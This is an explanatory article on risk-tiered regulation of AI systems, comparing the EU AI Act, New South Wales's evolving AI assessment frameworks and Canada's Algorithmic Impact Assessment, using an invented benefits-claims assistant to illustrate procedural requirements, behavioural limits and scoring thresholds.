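# Risk-tiered regulation of AI systems: procedural requirements and behavioural limits

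## What a risk tier is and what it can decide

Risk-tiered regulation sorts AI systems, or their uses, into a few ordered categories, called risk tiers, according to how much harm they could do, and sets different rules for each tier. The best-known example is the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which bans some uses, puts heavy duties on others, requires only disclosure in milder cases and leaves the rest alone. Canada and the Australian state of New South Wales grade their own governments' AI projects by risk, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes risk-based regulation as the dominant approach worldwide.

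Risk tiers are meant to keep rules proportionate to risk. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, writes in *Risk levels*, its guide to the Act, that the great majority of AI applications pose no particular risk, including spam filters, product suggestions and computer games. A full safety assessment of every spam filter would cost far more than it could save. Recital 26, as published by the European Commission, therefore ties the type and content of rules to "the intensity and scope of the risks". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, adds that regulators have limited staff, and light rules for minor uses free them to deal with serious ones.

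Schemes differ in what a higher tier changes and in how often anyone reassesses the risk. A higher tier may require people to do more before and after they deploy a system, or it may restrict the system itself.

### What the rating measures

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them for each possible event and add up the products:

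expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of an event E, and s(E) is the severity of the harm it causes. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that these definitions leave much unspecified, including what counts as an event.

The probability that an AI system causes harm depends on whether the event is one decision going wrong or at least one going wrong in a year. Suppose, in an invented example used throughout this section, that a benefits agency buys an AI assistant that checks claims for income support against the rules and can approve or refuse them. One claim in 10,000 ends in a wrongful refusal that causes a family to lose its home. The probability sounds negligible for a single claim, at 0.01 percent, but the agency handles 50,000 claims a year. It should therefore expect five families a year to lose their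 homes this way, and the probability of at least one is above 99 percent.

Severity is harder still, because a lost home and a loss of privacy can't be measured in the same unit. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that assessors can still rank harms in order without assigning each one a value. They also point out that multiplying severity by probability can make an extreme but very unlikely harm look minor. They read the AI Act as having assessors consider severity first, and probability only for harms that are severe enough. An assessor who started with probability would put some systems in a different tier.

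A rating also depends on which safeguards the assessor counts. Inherent risk is the risk of a use before any safeguards; for the assistant, it is the risk of software deciding alone whether poor households receive money. Residual risk is the risk that remains after counting the agency's caseworkers, appeals and checks. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Act classifies a system by the risk it would pose without regulatory intervention, and the duties then have to bring the residual risk down to an acceptable level. The distinction matters because, if residual risk set the tier, the agency could announce an appeals desk, drop a tier, and escape the review that would have shown whether the desk worked.

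Who must find the risk acceptable is a separate question. NC State's *Orange Book Principles*, a summary of the UK government's guidance on risk management, measures residual risk against the organisation's own risk appetite. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, no major AI framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

Inherent and residual risk usually describe a system in general, while current risk is estimated for the present moment or situation. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (2023) gives the example of an attacker taking over a vehicle's GPS, an attack that should be rated differently in a parking lot than on a highway. The assistant's current risk might rise sharply in the week after parliament changes the benefit rules, if the software still applies the old ones.

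### How a system gets its tier

Laws most often assign risk tiers by listing uses. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions on who qualifies for welfare, so the assistant would fall in the high-risk tier unless its provider took it off the list by arguing that this particular system poses no significant risk. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) turns the Act's rules into a sequence of questions: whether the law covers the system, whether the system meets the legal definition of AI, whether it is meant for a prohibited practice, whether it falls under listed product-safety laws or listed uses, and, if so, whether an exemption applies. The user answers yes or no, or picks from a menu, and never calculates a probability.

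A list can still be hard to apply. When 78 practitioners at a large industrial company tried the tool, they struggled with the legal definitions and the law's scope, though explanations and worked examples helped. Schnitzer and colleagues also had to let a system belong to two tiers at once, because a high-risk product can also owe the disclosure duties of the limited-risk tier. They contrast this with the EU's rules for medical devices, which also sort products into classes by written criteria but have been applied for decades.

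A scored questionnaire converts answers about a system's features into points. Canada's federal government uses one with four impact levels. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed scoring method, rates impact from 1 to 5. A leak of personal data, physical harm or a regulatory breach scores 5, a model's false statements score 3, and faults in a prototype score 1 or 2. Scores permit finer grading than a list does, but somebody has to choose the points, and that choice involves value judgments, such as whether a data leak should score the same as physical harm, as it does in *CORTEX*.

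Live measurement estimates risk while the system runs, instead of using a form. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for vehicles and machinery. Engineers normally fix safety settings at design time, based on worst-case assumptions. A machine that tracks its surroundings could adjust those settings using measures such as time to collision, which is the number of seconds before two objects meet if neither changes course. Much of the appeal is better performance, because a machine that can distinguish harmless situations from dangerous ones may keep working where a worst-case rule would have stopped it.

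Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, extend the idea to AI systems generally. They define a risk budget B, with shares for data, hardware and models, and require the system's expected harm R to stay within it (R ≤ B). Their monitor infers the state of each component from how the system behaves and never observes R, so a live measurement is also an estimate, and it depends on a model that may be wrong. People must still decide what counts as harm and how large the budget should be.

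Whoever rates a system's risk may have an interest in the result, a problem Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". If a provider treats harms it has never observed as having zero probability, it has a reason to collect little data. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) raises a similar worry that firms can avoid a high-risk category by splitting a system into parts or rebranding it. It also notes that a system fairly rated as low-risk can become dangerous after someone builds it into a larger decision process, even if everyone acts in good faith.

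### What a tier triggers, and when someone rates the risk

A procedural requirement is a duty on people or organisations to carry out a step, such as a pilot, a review, an assessment or record-keeping. A behavioural limit is a rule on what the system itself may do, such as a top speed, a banned function or an action it may not take alone. Both kinds of rule ultimately bind a person or an organisation, because courts cannot fine software. An inspector would check a procedural requirement by asking for records such as committee minutes, and a behavioural limit by trying to make the system break it.

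Some rules can be either procedural requirements or behavioural limits, depending on how an agency implements them. "A caseworker must check every refusal" is a procedural requirement if the refusal letter goes out whether or not anyone has opened the file. It is a behavioural limit if the software cannot send the letter until a caseworker approves it.

Before launch, the agency rates the benefits assistant as high-risk, and that tier brings a procedural requirement. The assistant must complete a three-month pilot in one region and then get a committee's approval. Once the committee approves it, the assistant may do everything the agency designed it to do, including refusing claims. The agency then adds a behavioural limit that the assistant may never refuse a claim alone. This limit applies whatever the current risk, even after a year without mistakes.

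Later the agency has caseworkers re-check a random sample of the assistant's approvals every week. If the measured error rate rises above 3 percent, the assistant can no longer approve claims. This is also a behavioural limit, but it now depends on current risk. The agency could instead have made the same measurement trigger a procedural requirement, such as a duty to convene a review within two days while the assistant continues to approve claims.

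Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes "if-then" triggers of this mixed kind for public bodies, in which a warning sign may lead to an independent review or to suspension. The paper names benefits administration among the sensitive sectors.

Between a single rating and a continuous one lies the periodic rating. Xavier suggests quarterly or half-yearly reviews. A US budget office memorandum from the Biden years, which Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, describe, called on federal agencies to test AI in real conditions at least once a year and after significant changes. For the assistant, all the combinations look like this:

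| When someone rates the risk | A step for people | A limit on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before launch | The agency runs a pilot and a committee decides on approval | The assistant may never refuse a claim alone |
| At intervals | A poor yearly rating obliges the agency to commission an outside audit | The yearly rating sets the largest payment the assistant may approve alone |
| Continuously | A high error rate obliges the agency to convene a review | A high error rate removes the assistant's power to approve claims |

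These two questions are separate. A rule may restrict the system based on a judgment made years ago, or it may respond within the hour but only require people to meet. People easily confuse the two questions because committees tend to meet before launch and automatic limits tend to respond to a sensor.

### Thresholds and fallback states

The 3 percent in the example is a threshold, the measured value at which the tier changes and different requirements or limits apply. Thresholds are much older than AI regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe the food-safety system for American meat processors. Under it, firms identify the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each point and state how often they will check each point. If a reading falls outside the limit, the firm must find and remove the cause and keep the affected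 food off the market.

A risk tier can be based on a measure of something other than harm. *Bounding the Black Box* notes that the AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That threshold is exact, but the amount of computation used in training is only a proxy for danger.

Even when a threshold does track errors, chance in the sampling can trigger it wrongly or keep it from triggering. Suppose caseworkers re-check 200 approvals a week and the assistant's true error rate is a steady 2 percent. The measured rate will still exceed 3 percent in about one week in nine, and the assistant will lose its power to approve claims for no good reason. If the true rate doubles to 4 percent, the same size of sample will miss the problem in about three weeks out of ten. Re-checking 1,000 approvals cuts the false alarms to roughly one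 week in eighty but takes five times the labour. The agency also needs a rule for giving the power back. Once the assistant stops approving claims, there are no new approvals to sample, so the assistant would have to keep recording what it would have decided.

A fallback state is the safer condition a system must move to when a limit takes effect during operation and it may no longer continue as it was. It might stop, for example, or hand over to a person. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering safety-critical systems, provides for automatic checks during operation whose results the system can use to return to a safe state. The assistant's fallback might be to sort the documents and pass every claim to a caseworker. That may not be safer if too few caseworkers remain to clear the queue, because families would then wait unpaid, which is the same sort of harm the threshold was meant to prevent.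 Schneider and colleagues report a similar doubt about cars that hand control back to the driver, who may need more time to take over than the car's sensors can provide.

### Means, results and management

Scholars of regulation drew related distinctions long before anyone regulated AI. Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Rules on means prescribe the technology or the steps, and rules on results prescribe the outcome. Management-based regulation requires firms to plan for and manage their own risks, without fixing the result or the technical means. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, write that traditional environmental rules on means and results treated the firm as a "black box", whereas management-based rules reach into how managers run it. Most procedural requirements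 for AI are management-based. Behavioural limits can fall into different families. "Never refuse a claim alone" prescribes a means, while "keep wrongful approvals under 3 percent" prescribes a result. The meat processors' limits came out of management-based regulation, since the law required a plan and each firm wrote its own limits into it. The line between means and results can also blur. The Mercatus Center quotes an American court's remark that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring the vehicle to have lights. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based regulation for AI but accept that it can sit alongside narrow fixed rules, such as one that makes a chatbot answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reaches a compatible view of AI agents, which are systems that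 carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools. It concludes that regulators can still base rules for agents on outcomes, compliance with guidelines and governance of risk, though they may have to rely more on firms to devise their own safeguards.

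## New South Wales: pilots, a review committee and documentation

The Australian state of New South Wales has required its agencies to assess their AI projects since March 2022. According to iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*, the plan came weeks after the state Ombudsman revealed that Revenue NSW had unlawfully used an automated system to recover debts between 2016 and 2019. The system had no human oversight and in some cases emptied vulnerable people's bank accounts. Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, call the scheme one of the longest-running compulsory frameworks for AI that they could find in the OECD. The government has since rewritten it twice, changing which projects an outside committee reviews and whether an agency's safeguards count towards a project's rating.

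### The 2022 framework, step by step

An agency using the first version, the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework*, begins by checking whether the framework applies. It covers AI that the agency builds or customises, and exempts common commercial products used as sold, such as a satnav. The agency then names four responsible officers, who must be different people, one each for the use of the AI's output, the project's outcomes, the system's technical performance and the data.

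The officers rate the project against lists of risk factors, such as physical harm, a wrongly issued fine or the loss of an entitlement. The five ratings are very low, low, midrange, high and very high. For harms to people, low means the harm is reversible with negligible consequences, midrange means it is reversible with moderate consequences, and very high means it is significant or irreversible. An example of irreversible harm is wrongly denying someone a pension with no way to overturn the decision. The officers rate residual risk, which means they assume their planned safeguards will be in place.

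To help them choose, the framework places typical systems on the scale. It rates an automated door as low and a public-facing chatbot or a red-light camera as midrange. A loan application system that decides routine cases and refers exceptions to staff is high, and software that reviews eligibility for benefits on its own is very high.

Officers then answer 25 questions on community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, accountability and procurement. Each possible answer comes with an instruction. A "yes" usually lets the project continue once the officers have written down their reasons, while other answers require them to consult, get legal advice, pause or stop. Officers cannot answer some questions until somebody has tried the system. If the project proceeds anyway, the NSW Government tells them to treat each unanswered question as a midrange risk, start with a pilot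 and watch closely for harm. This rule prevents an agency from getting a low risk rating because it doesn't know the answer, but it assigns only a midrange rating even where the unknown harm could be severe. Canada's federal questionnaire also has a rule for unknown answers.

Finally, the officers classify the system as operational or non-operational. Operational AI uses live or nearly live data to prompt a person to act, or acts by itself. Non-operational AI produces analysis from historical data. An operational system can be harmless, like the board at a bus stop that shows when the next bus will arrive, but one that recommends or makes decisions against someone's interests will probably rate high or very high. The rating and the classification together set the agency's duties:

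| System and rating | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Operational, very low or low | Pilot first, with continuing controls and monitoring |
| Operational, midrange | Get project-specific legal advice and document the public benefits, then pilot with controls and monitoring |
| Operational, high or very high | Do all of the above, hold a formal review after the pilot and plan regular external risk audits; an external review committee is recommended |
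| Non-operational, but informing policy or other important decisions | Review the safeguards and make sure there are enough controls |
| Non-operational, for reporting only | Continue with controls and monitoring |

Every operational system needs a pilot, even at the lowest rating. Higher ratings also require a formal review and the involvement of lawyers and outsiders. The difference between midrange and high is smaller than it appears in the table, because a formal benefits review must also follow the pilot if midrange harms to people remain.

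Elsewhere, the same document makes external review compulsory for any project that costs more than 5 million Australian dollars in total, receives money from the Digital Restart Fund (a state fund for digital projects), or has a residual risk of midrange or higher. This conflicts with the table, which only recommends a committee, and only when the risk is high or above. *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024), a set of replies to parliament from the NSW Department of Customer Service, supports the stricter reading, under which a midrange project had to go to the committee.

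The committee's advice does not bind the agency. An agency that rejects a recommendation must record the decision and its reasons, and its responsible officers remain answerable for the outcome. The record provides some check because the public may be able to obtain it under the state's information-access law.

### What a pilot can find

In a pilot, an agency runs a system on a small scale before extending it to everyone. This can reveal things that a form can't, such as whether staff trust the system's output too readily. But the NSW Government warns that testing can cause harm if the system is already making decisions that matter, even when the testers are volunteers.

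The 2022 framework does not set a length, number of cases or pass mark for pilots, and a small pilot is likely to miss rare harms. For example, the invented benefits assistant wrongly refuses one claim in every 10,000 in a way that makes a family lose its home. A pilot of 1,000 claims would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no such refusal, and the agency would need roughly 30,000 claims for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A small pilot can still find frequent faults. If a chatbot misreads one question in twenty, its testers will almost certainly notice within the first hundred questions.

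### Fewer projects for the committee

In 2024 the government renamed the scheme the AI Assessment Framework and narrowed external review. InnovationAus reported that from October of that year, only systems with high residual risk would have to undergo this review. A project whose risk stayed at midrange still needed a pilot and an independent risk audit, but according to Bello y Villarino and colleagues, the agency only had to consider going to the committee.

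Official accounts differ on what happened to the cost trigger. The NSW Government's *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology* says the committee reviews projects that both cost more than 5 million dollars and carry higher risk. Slides by an official at Digital NSW, the state's digital agency, show smaller projects going to the committee as well. According to Bateman (2025) in *NSW Digital Journey*, every project with high or very high residual risk must go to the committee, and cost affects only how it gets there.

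Agencies still rated their own residual risk, so an optimistic rating could keep a project away from the committee, and even honest assessors could disagree. Under the entry test in the 2024 version, an agency had to complete the full assessment if a system showed any of six signs of potentially elevated risk, such as influencing an administrative decision. Bello y Villarino and colleagues had two people apply this test to 34 government systems. The two agreed on 18, or 53 percent, compared with about a third if they had chosen randomly among the three possible answers. They worked from short descriptions, and in most of the disagreements one of them could not tell. Agency assessors would know their own systems better, so they would probably disagree less often.

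### The 2026 redesign

In February 2026 the government announced a new version of the assessment that gives agencies much less say in the rating. An official told Digital NSW that the old assessment took more than 40 hours and that agencies had to judge their own level of risk. The new one takes about 15 minutes and opens with 16 questions on matters such as the system's autonomy, its data and the decisions it influences. Built-in scoring turns the answers into a rating. The workbook then lists the agency's duties, and as Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* points out, the agency cannot choose them.

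The opening questions rate inherent risk, which New South Wales calls intrinsic risk, so in principle an agency can no longer lower a system's tier by promising a way to appeal. CSIRO, the national science agency, helped to develop the redesign through its Data61 arm and describes it in *Building Trust in Government AI*. The paper treats a system's purpose, the irreversibility of its harms and the vulnerability of the people it affects as intrinsic, but classes autonomy and the means of redress as "design risks", which an agency can reduce. Since the 16 questions also cover autonomy, an agency may still get a lower rating by giving its system less autonomy.

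Four layers of logic process the answers. The first flags uses that are high-risk by nature, such as those involving health, safety or fundamental rights. The second flags dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. The third is a safety net for high risks that the others have missed. The last adds up a score and compares it with the earlier results, since a mismatch can reveal an unusual case. According to CSIRO, the layers combine rules with scoring because fixed rules can miss context, while scores become inconsistent if the thresholds are not well calibrated.

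Agencies can choose to answer a longer set of questions, which leads to further risks and suggested controls, but they must sign off and file the assessment result. Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), a web page since updated for the redesign, requires agencies to repeat the assessment whenever a system's features, data, purpose or decision context changes. Projects above 5 million dollars, or with Digital Restart Fund money, now receive extra central oversight to confirm that the agency has complied, but referral to the committee depends on a high or critical rating.

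The table below compares the duties in the 2024 and 2026 versions. The 2024 column includes duties from the NSW Government's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024), which assigns responsibilities to executives, managers and product owners.

| Rating | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Consider a pilot if the risk could grow | Meet the legal and policy requirements that the workbook lists; sign and file the assessment |
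| Midrange or medium | Run a pilot and an independent risk audit; have an incident plan and a tested appeals process that includes a person | Complete the assurance activities that the workbook generates; sign and file the assessment |
| High, very high or critical | Submit to the committee and arrange an independent audit; be able to explain outputs and trace decisions to their data | As for medium, and also enter the system in the agency's AI register and refer it to the committee |

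Pilots are less prominent in the new version. Digital NSW lists privacy and human rights impact assessments and a cybersecurity review as examples of mandatory activities. An agency can complete all of these before anyone uses the system.

### The test on 2,400 use cases

CSIRO reports a test of the new logic on more than 2,400 AI use cases. Twenty were reference cases with known ratings, drawn from real state projects, examples in the EU's AI Act and databases of past incidents. The results matched expectations, and the logic consistently identified the high-risk cases, but CSIRO publishes no error rates.

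A test like this can show that the rules are consistent, so that the workbook does not rate an obviously dangerous use as harmless when someone describes it correctly. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy. The other cases have no known ratings, so they can expose odd results but cannot show how often the workbook is wrong. Even a perfect score on 20 randomly chosen cases would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The reference cases were not a random sample, and CSIRO lists the AI Act and incident databases among the framework's sources, so some of the test material may resemble what shaped the rules.

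The test also leaves out the official filling in the form. Two people could describe the same system differently and get different ratings even if the logic is flawless. CSIRO ran usability tests with non-technical staff and reports less fatigue and greater clarity, but these results don't show that staff give the same answers. Finding out whether systems with high ratings go on to cause more harm than the rest would also require records from systems in use.

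### The Operational Policy and what it leaves out

In August 2026 the state replaced its AI Ethics Policy with an AI Operational Policy. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that every agency must appoint an accountable official, register all its AI uses on a central platform and refer high-risk and critical-risk uses to the committee. Previously every use had to go through the assessment, but registration now determines which uses need it. The policy does not bind local councils, universities or suppliers.

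It also excludes standard automation that follows predefined logic and generates no predictions or recommendations for decisions. Gliddon's examples include scripts and deterministic rules-based processes. This exclusion may leave a large gap. Bello y Villarino and colleagues examined 163 automated systems that state agencies were using or developing in early 2024. They could classify 113 with reasonable confidence, and judged that 49 of those posed potentially elevated risk. Twenty-nine of the 49 did not count as AI under the EU's definition, which is tighter than the state's own. Those 29 included a tool that helps classify prison inmates and a system that can register births automatically.

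Bello y Villarino and colleagues stress that agencies may be running all 29 with great care. But they cite Revenue NSW's debt-recovery system as proof that simple automation can do harm, and the current policy could well leave out a similar system.

### One chatbot under three sets of rules

The 2022 framework lists a public-facing chatbot as an example of midrange risk. If its residual risk stayed at that level, the agency needed legal advice, a pilot, continuing monitoring and a committee review. From October 2024, committee review was no longer compulsory for that residual rating, although Digital NSW's *What's new in the Digital Assurance Framework and AI Assessment Framework* says the state had begun to designate all generative AI as higher risk.

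In 2026, New South Wales treats a chatbot that helps people apply for government services as high risk. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* explains that the chatbot could collect sensitive personal information and can influence the advice people receive. The agency must carry out a privacy impact assessment and cybersecurity and legal reviews, meet accessibility requirements, and submit the chatbot to the review committee.

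The move from midrange to high changes less than it seems, because both the 2022 and the 2026 versions can require legal advice and a committee. The two examples also differ slightly, since the second covers only chatbots that help with applications. Three of the disagreements between the two raters in the 2024 exercise concerned chatbots with narrower jobs, such as planning visitors' itineraries or answering questions about leave. One rater thought the chatbots' autonomy made them potentially elevated risks, while the other thought the narrow range of their answers kept them below that threshold.

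Digital NSW presents EduChat, a chatbot for schools that went through the 2022 framework, as a success. An official credits the project's risk assessment and mitigation with keeping conversations safe on sensitive topics such as mental health. The account contains no figures, and it comes from the office that runs the assurance process.

### What the committee has done

The committee first met in April 2021, according to Digital NSW's *Strategy Overview*. InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office* reported that the former human rights commissioner Edward Santow became its first independent chair in 2025. Its members include outside experts and public servants, among them the head of Digital NSW and an assistant police commissioner. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* still describes the committee's role as advisory, with agencies "retaining full decision-making authority".

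In its first year, the committee passed a dozen assessments of high-value or high-risk projects. Brookes reported in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that all of them needed changes to pass. The projects ranged from health and emergency services to facial matching meant to speed up checks on people who work with children. Because the committee required changes to every project it passed, it was probably not approving them automatically. But a change could be as small as a rewritten paragraph or as large as the removal of a whole function. The count covers only projects that passed, and it doesn't show how many agencies withdrew a project or ignored later advice, or whether the changes prevented any harm.

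A dozen reviews is also hard to judge without knowing how many projects agencies should have submitted. iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector* quotes the Ombudsman's 2024 survey of such tools, which found "little evidence of any external or independent assessment". However, many of those tools were not AI and never had to go to the committee. iTnews' *NSW auditor* reports that the state's auditor later worried the government-wide framework might lack enough detail for agencies further along in adopting AI.

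### Do the tiers ever limit the system?

Almost all of these duties fall on the people running a project. They can get legal advice, run a pilot and submit a chatbot for committee review, and the chatbot can still give any answer its designers allow. A few provisions look like exceptions.

The strongest requirements in the 2022 framework come from answers that halt a project. An agency must pause if people have no easy and inexpensive way to appeal, or if an operational system has no performance measures. It must not proceed if nobody considered an alternative to AI. These rules determine whether a project goes ahead but don't limit what the system does afterwards. Some also allow exceptions. A project that could cause irreversible harm may proceed with clear legal advice and an ethics committee's approval, and one of the printed answers is "yes, but it's better than existing systems".

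The requirement for human intervention comes closer to a behavioural limit. Agencies with operational AI must ensure that people can intervene. If nobody can explain a system's output, the agency must consider and document the role of human judgement before anyone acts on that output. These requirements limit the system only if the software has to wait for a person, and the framework lets the agency decide whether it does. The December 2024 guidance includes a broader principle that AI should "augment, rather than replace" human decision-making where its use could create harm, but it makes executives and managers responsible for applying that principle.

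The state's AI strategy goes further. According to the Digital NSW overview, AI "will not be used to make unilateral decisions" that affect citizens or their human rights. Taken literally, this is a behavioural limit that would prevent the benefits assistant from ever refusing a claim alone. Yet the 2022 risk scale lists autonomous reviews of benefit eligibility as very high risk, and the table allows such a system to proceed, subject to legal advice and a pilot. The framework attributes the same commitment to the Ethics Policy, which the Operational Policy has since replaced. Gliddon's summary of the new requirements mentions no equivalent.

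The scheme comes closest to tracking current risk through monitoring. For operational systems that keep learning, the 2022 framework recommends checking and recalibrating performance monthly at low risk, weekly at moderate risk, and on a custom schedule at higher risk levels. It also suggests supervisory software that raises an alert when performance drifts. Staff recalibrate the system after an alert, but the framework sets no error rate at which the system automatically loses a function or switches to a fallback state.

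The system's behaviour affects its rating. On the 2022 scale, software whose recommendations a person carries out can count as midrange, while software that carries out its own decisions within a set range counts as high. The 2026 questions also cover autonomy, and separate state guidance has agencies define when a person must intervene in an AI agent's work. An agency therefore has a reason to restrict what its system may do alone, which may keep the system in a lower tier. The agency chooses that restriction, and if it later lets the system do more, it must answer the 16 questions again.

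## Canada: a scored questionnaire and four impact levels

Canada's federal government also rates its automated systems by questionnaire, but the rating itself determines whether a system may act without a person. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has been in effect since April 2019. It comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the staff of the ministerial committee that oversees federal administration. The directive requires departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system. This scored questionnaire places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring more procedural requirements, and Levels III and IV also impose a behavioural limit by requiring a person to make the final decision.

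The Government of Canada last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The scoring rules below date from May 2026, and the requirements for each level come from the 2023 text. The government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows that text alongside the amendments proposed in November 2024. The amended directive numbers its clauses differently from the proposed version, so its wording may differ too.

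### Which systems the directive covers

The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as awarding a benefit, admitting a traveller to Canada or hiring a public servant. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies whenever software contributes to such a decision, even if it only summarises a file for the officer who decides. Simple rules-based software can also fall under it, whereas the current New South Wales policy excludes standard automation. Canada makes an exception for software that only does a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

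A pilot counts as real use once its results affect real people, so a department must finish its assessment before such a pilot begins.

The directive binds about 97 institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which a separate law governs. It also excludes national security systems and any system that a department developed or bought before April 2020 and has not significantly changed since. The immigration department, for instance, has used a spreadsheet tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications for its officers. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers criticised the generic refusals that followed, while the department maintains that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Neither defence would exempt a newer tool of the same kind, because the directive also covers systems that are not AI, and the guide expressly includes summaries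 that officers use to determine eligibility.

### From answers to a level

The form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, which means the safeguards that a department has or plans. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum score for each part:

| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
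| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk questions | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation questions | 41 | 77 |

The risk answers add up to a raw score, R, and the mitigation answers to a separate score, M. A department earns a 15 percent deduction from R if M reaches 80 percent of its maximum. Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so in whole points the department needs 62:

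score = R, if M is 61 or less

score = 0.85 × R, if M is 62 or more

The score as a percentage of 169 then sets the level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0 to 25 percent, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50, Level III (high) from 51 to 75 and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100. The Secretariat calls the result the "current score", but it reflects only what the department wrote on the day it filled in the form, not current risk.

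Suppose the invented benefits assistant belonged to a Canadian department and had a raw score of 95, which is 56.2 percent of 169 and puts it at Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 80.75, or 47.8 percent, and the assistant drops to Level II, where it may refuse a family's claim by itself. With 61 points there is no deduction, so the assistant stays at Level III and a caseworker must make the decision.

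The deduction has this effect for raw scores from 87 to 99. Scores of 85 and 86 are harder to place because they come to 50.3 and 50.9 percent, and the published bands go from 50 to 51 without a rule for rounding. The deduction also moves systems with raw scores from 44 to 49 down to Level I, where no outside expert reviews them, and those with scores from 129 to 149 down to Level III, where a senior official approves them instead of the Treasury Board.

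The raw score roughly measures inherent risk, and the deduction gives partial credit for safeguards. The 80 percent bar stops a department from earning that credit with two or three token measures, and the 15 percent cap limits its size. But the deduction doesn't depend on whether the safeguards address the system's main danger. A department can miss any 15 of the 77 points and still qualify, and the last point it needs could come from a consultation. For a system near the boundary, the deduction can allow the department to drop the human decision, which may have been the most important safeguard.

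The weights are also open to argument. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. The questions about data can add 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's impact on people and the environment. If a department gave the worst possible answers on both the impact and the decision, those answers alone would total 60 points, or 35.5 percent, which is only Level II. A system that dangerous would surely score points elsewhere, but it would need 27 more to guarantee Level III. The published Canadian scoring has no step like the one in New South Wales, which now flags some uses as high-risk by nature before it adds up any score.

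### What each level requires

Some duties apply at every level. A department must get legal advice, test the system for bias, monitor its results and tell people how to challenge a decision. The 2023 text varies the following requirements by level:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
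| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | As for Level III |
| Explanation | Publish a general explanation of common results | Also explain each refusal or regulatory action to the person concerned | As for Level II | As for Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff complete them |
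| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant | Treasury Board |
| Who may decide | The system, without direct human involvement | As for Level I | A person must make the final decision | As for Level III |

The November 2024 draft raises the minimum requirements by requiring notice and training at every level and approval from an assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the program, for systems at Levels I and II. It keeps the existing approvals for Levels III and IV and the requirement that a human make the final decision.

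Peer review is the main outside check on the department's own rating. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first compares the answers on the form with the available evidence and confirms the impact level. If the assessment needs updating, the reviewer should not continue until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. But the department chooses the reviewers and may reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. Reviewers do not have to reproduce the system's results. The review is advisory, like that of the New South Wales committee, although the department must publish it or a plain-language summary before launch.

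Reviewers and departments have also lacked a clear standard to apply. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people looked for the standard they had to meet but nobody had developed one, according to the record on openparliament.ca. For example, a department can show that it tested for bias even if nobody has decided how much bias is too much.

### The human final decision

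Only the last row of the table limits what the system itself may do. At Levels III and IV, software may sort applications, score applicants and recommend refusals, but it may not make the final decision, whether favourable or unfavourable. The benefits assistant, which could refuse claims on its own at Level II, could not even approve them on its own at Level III. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the directive may extend to AI agents. If it does, the same limit would apply to agents at Levels III and IV.

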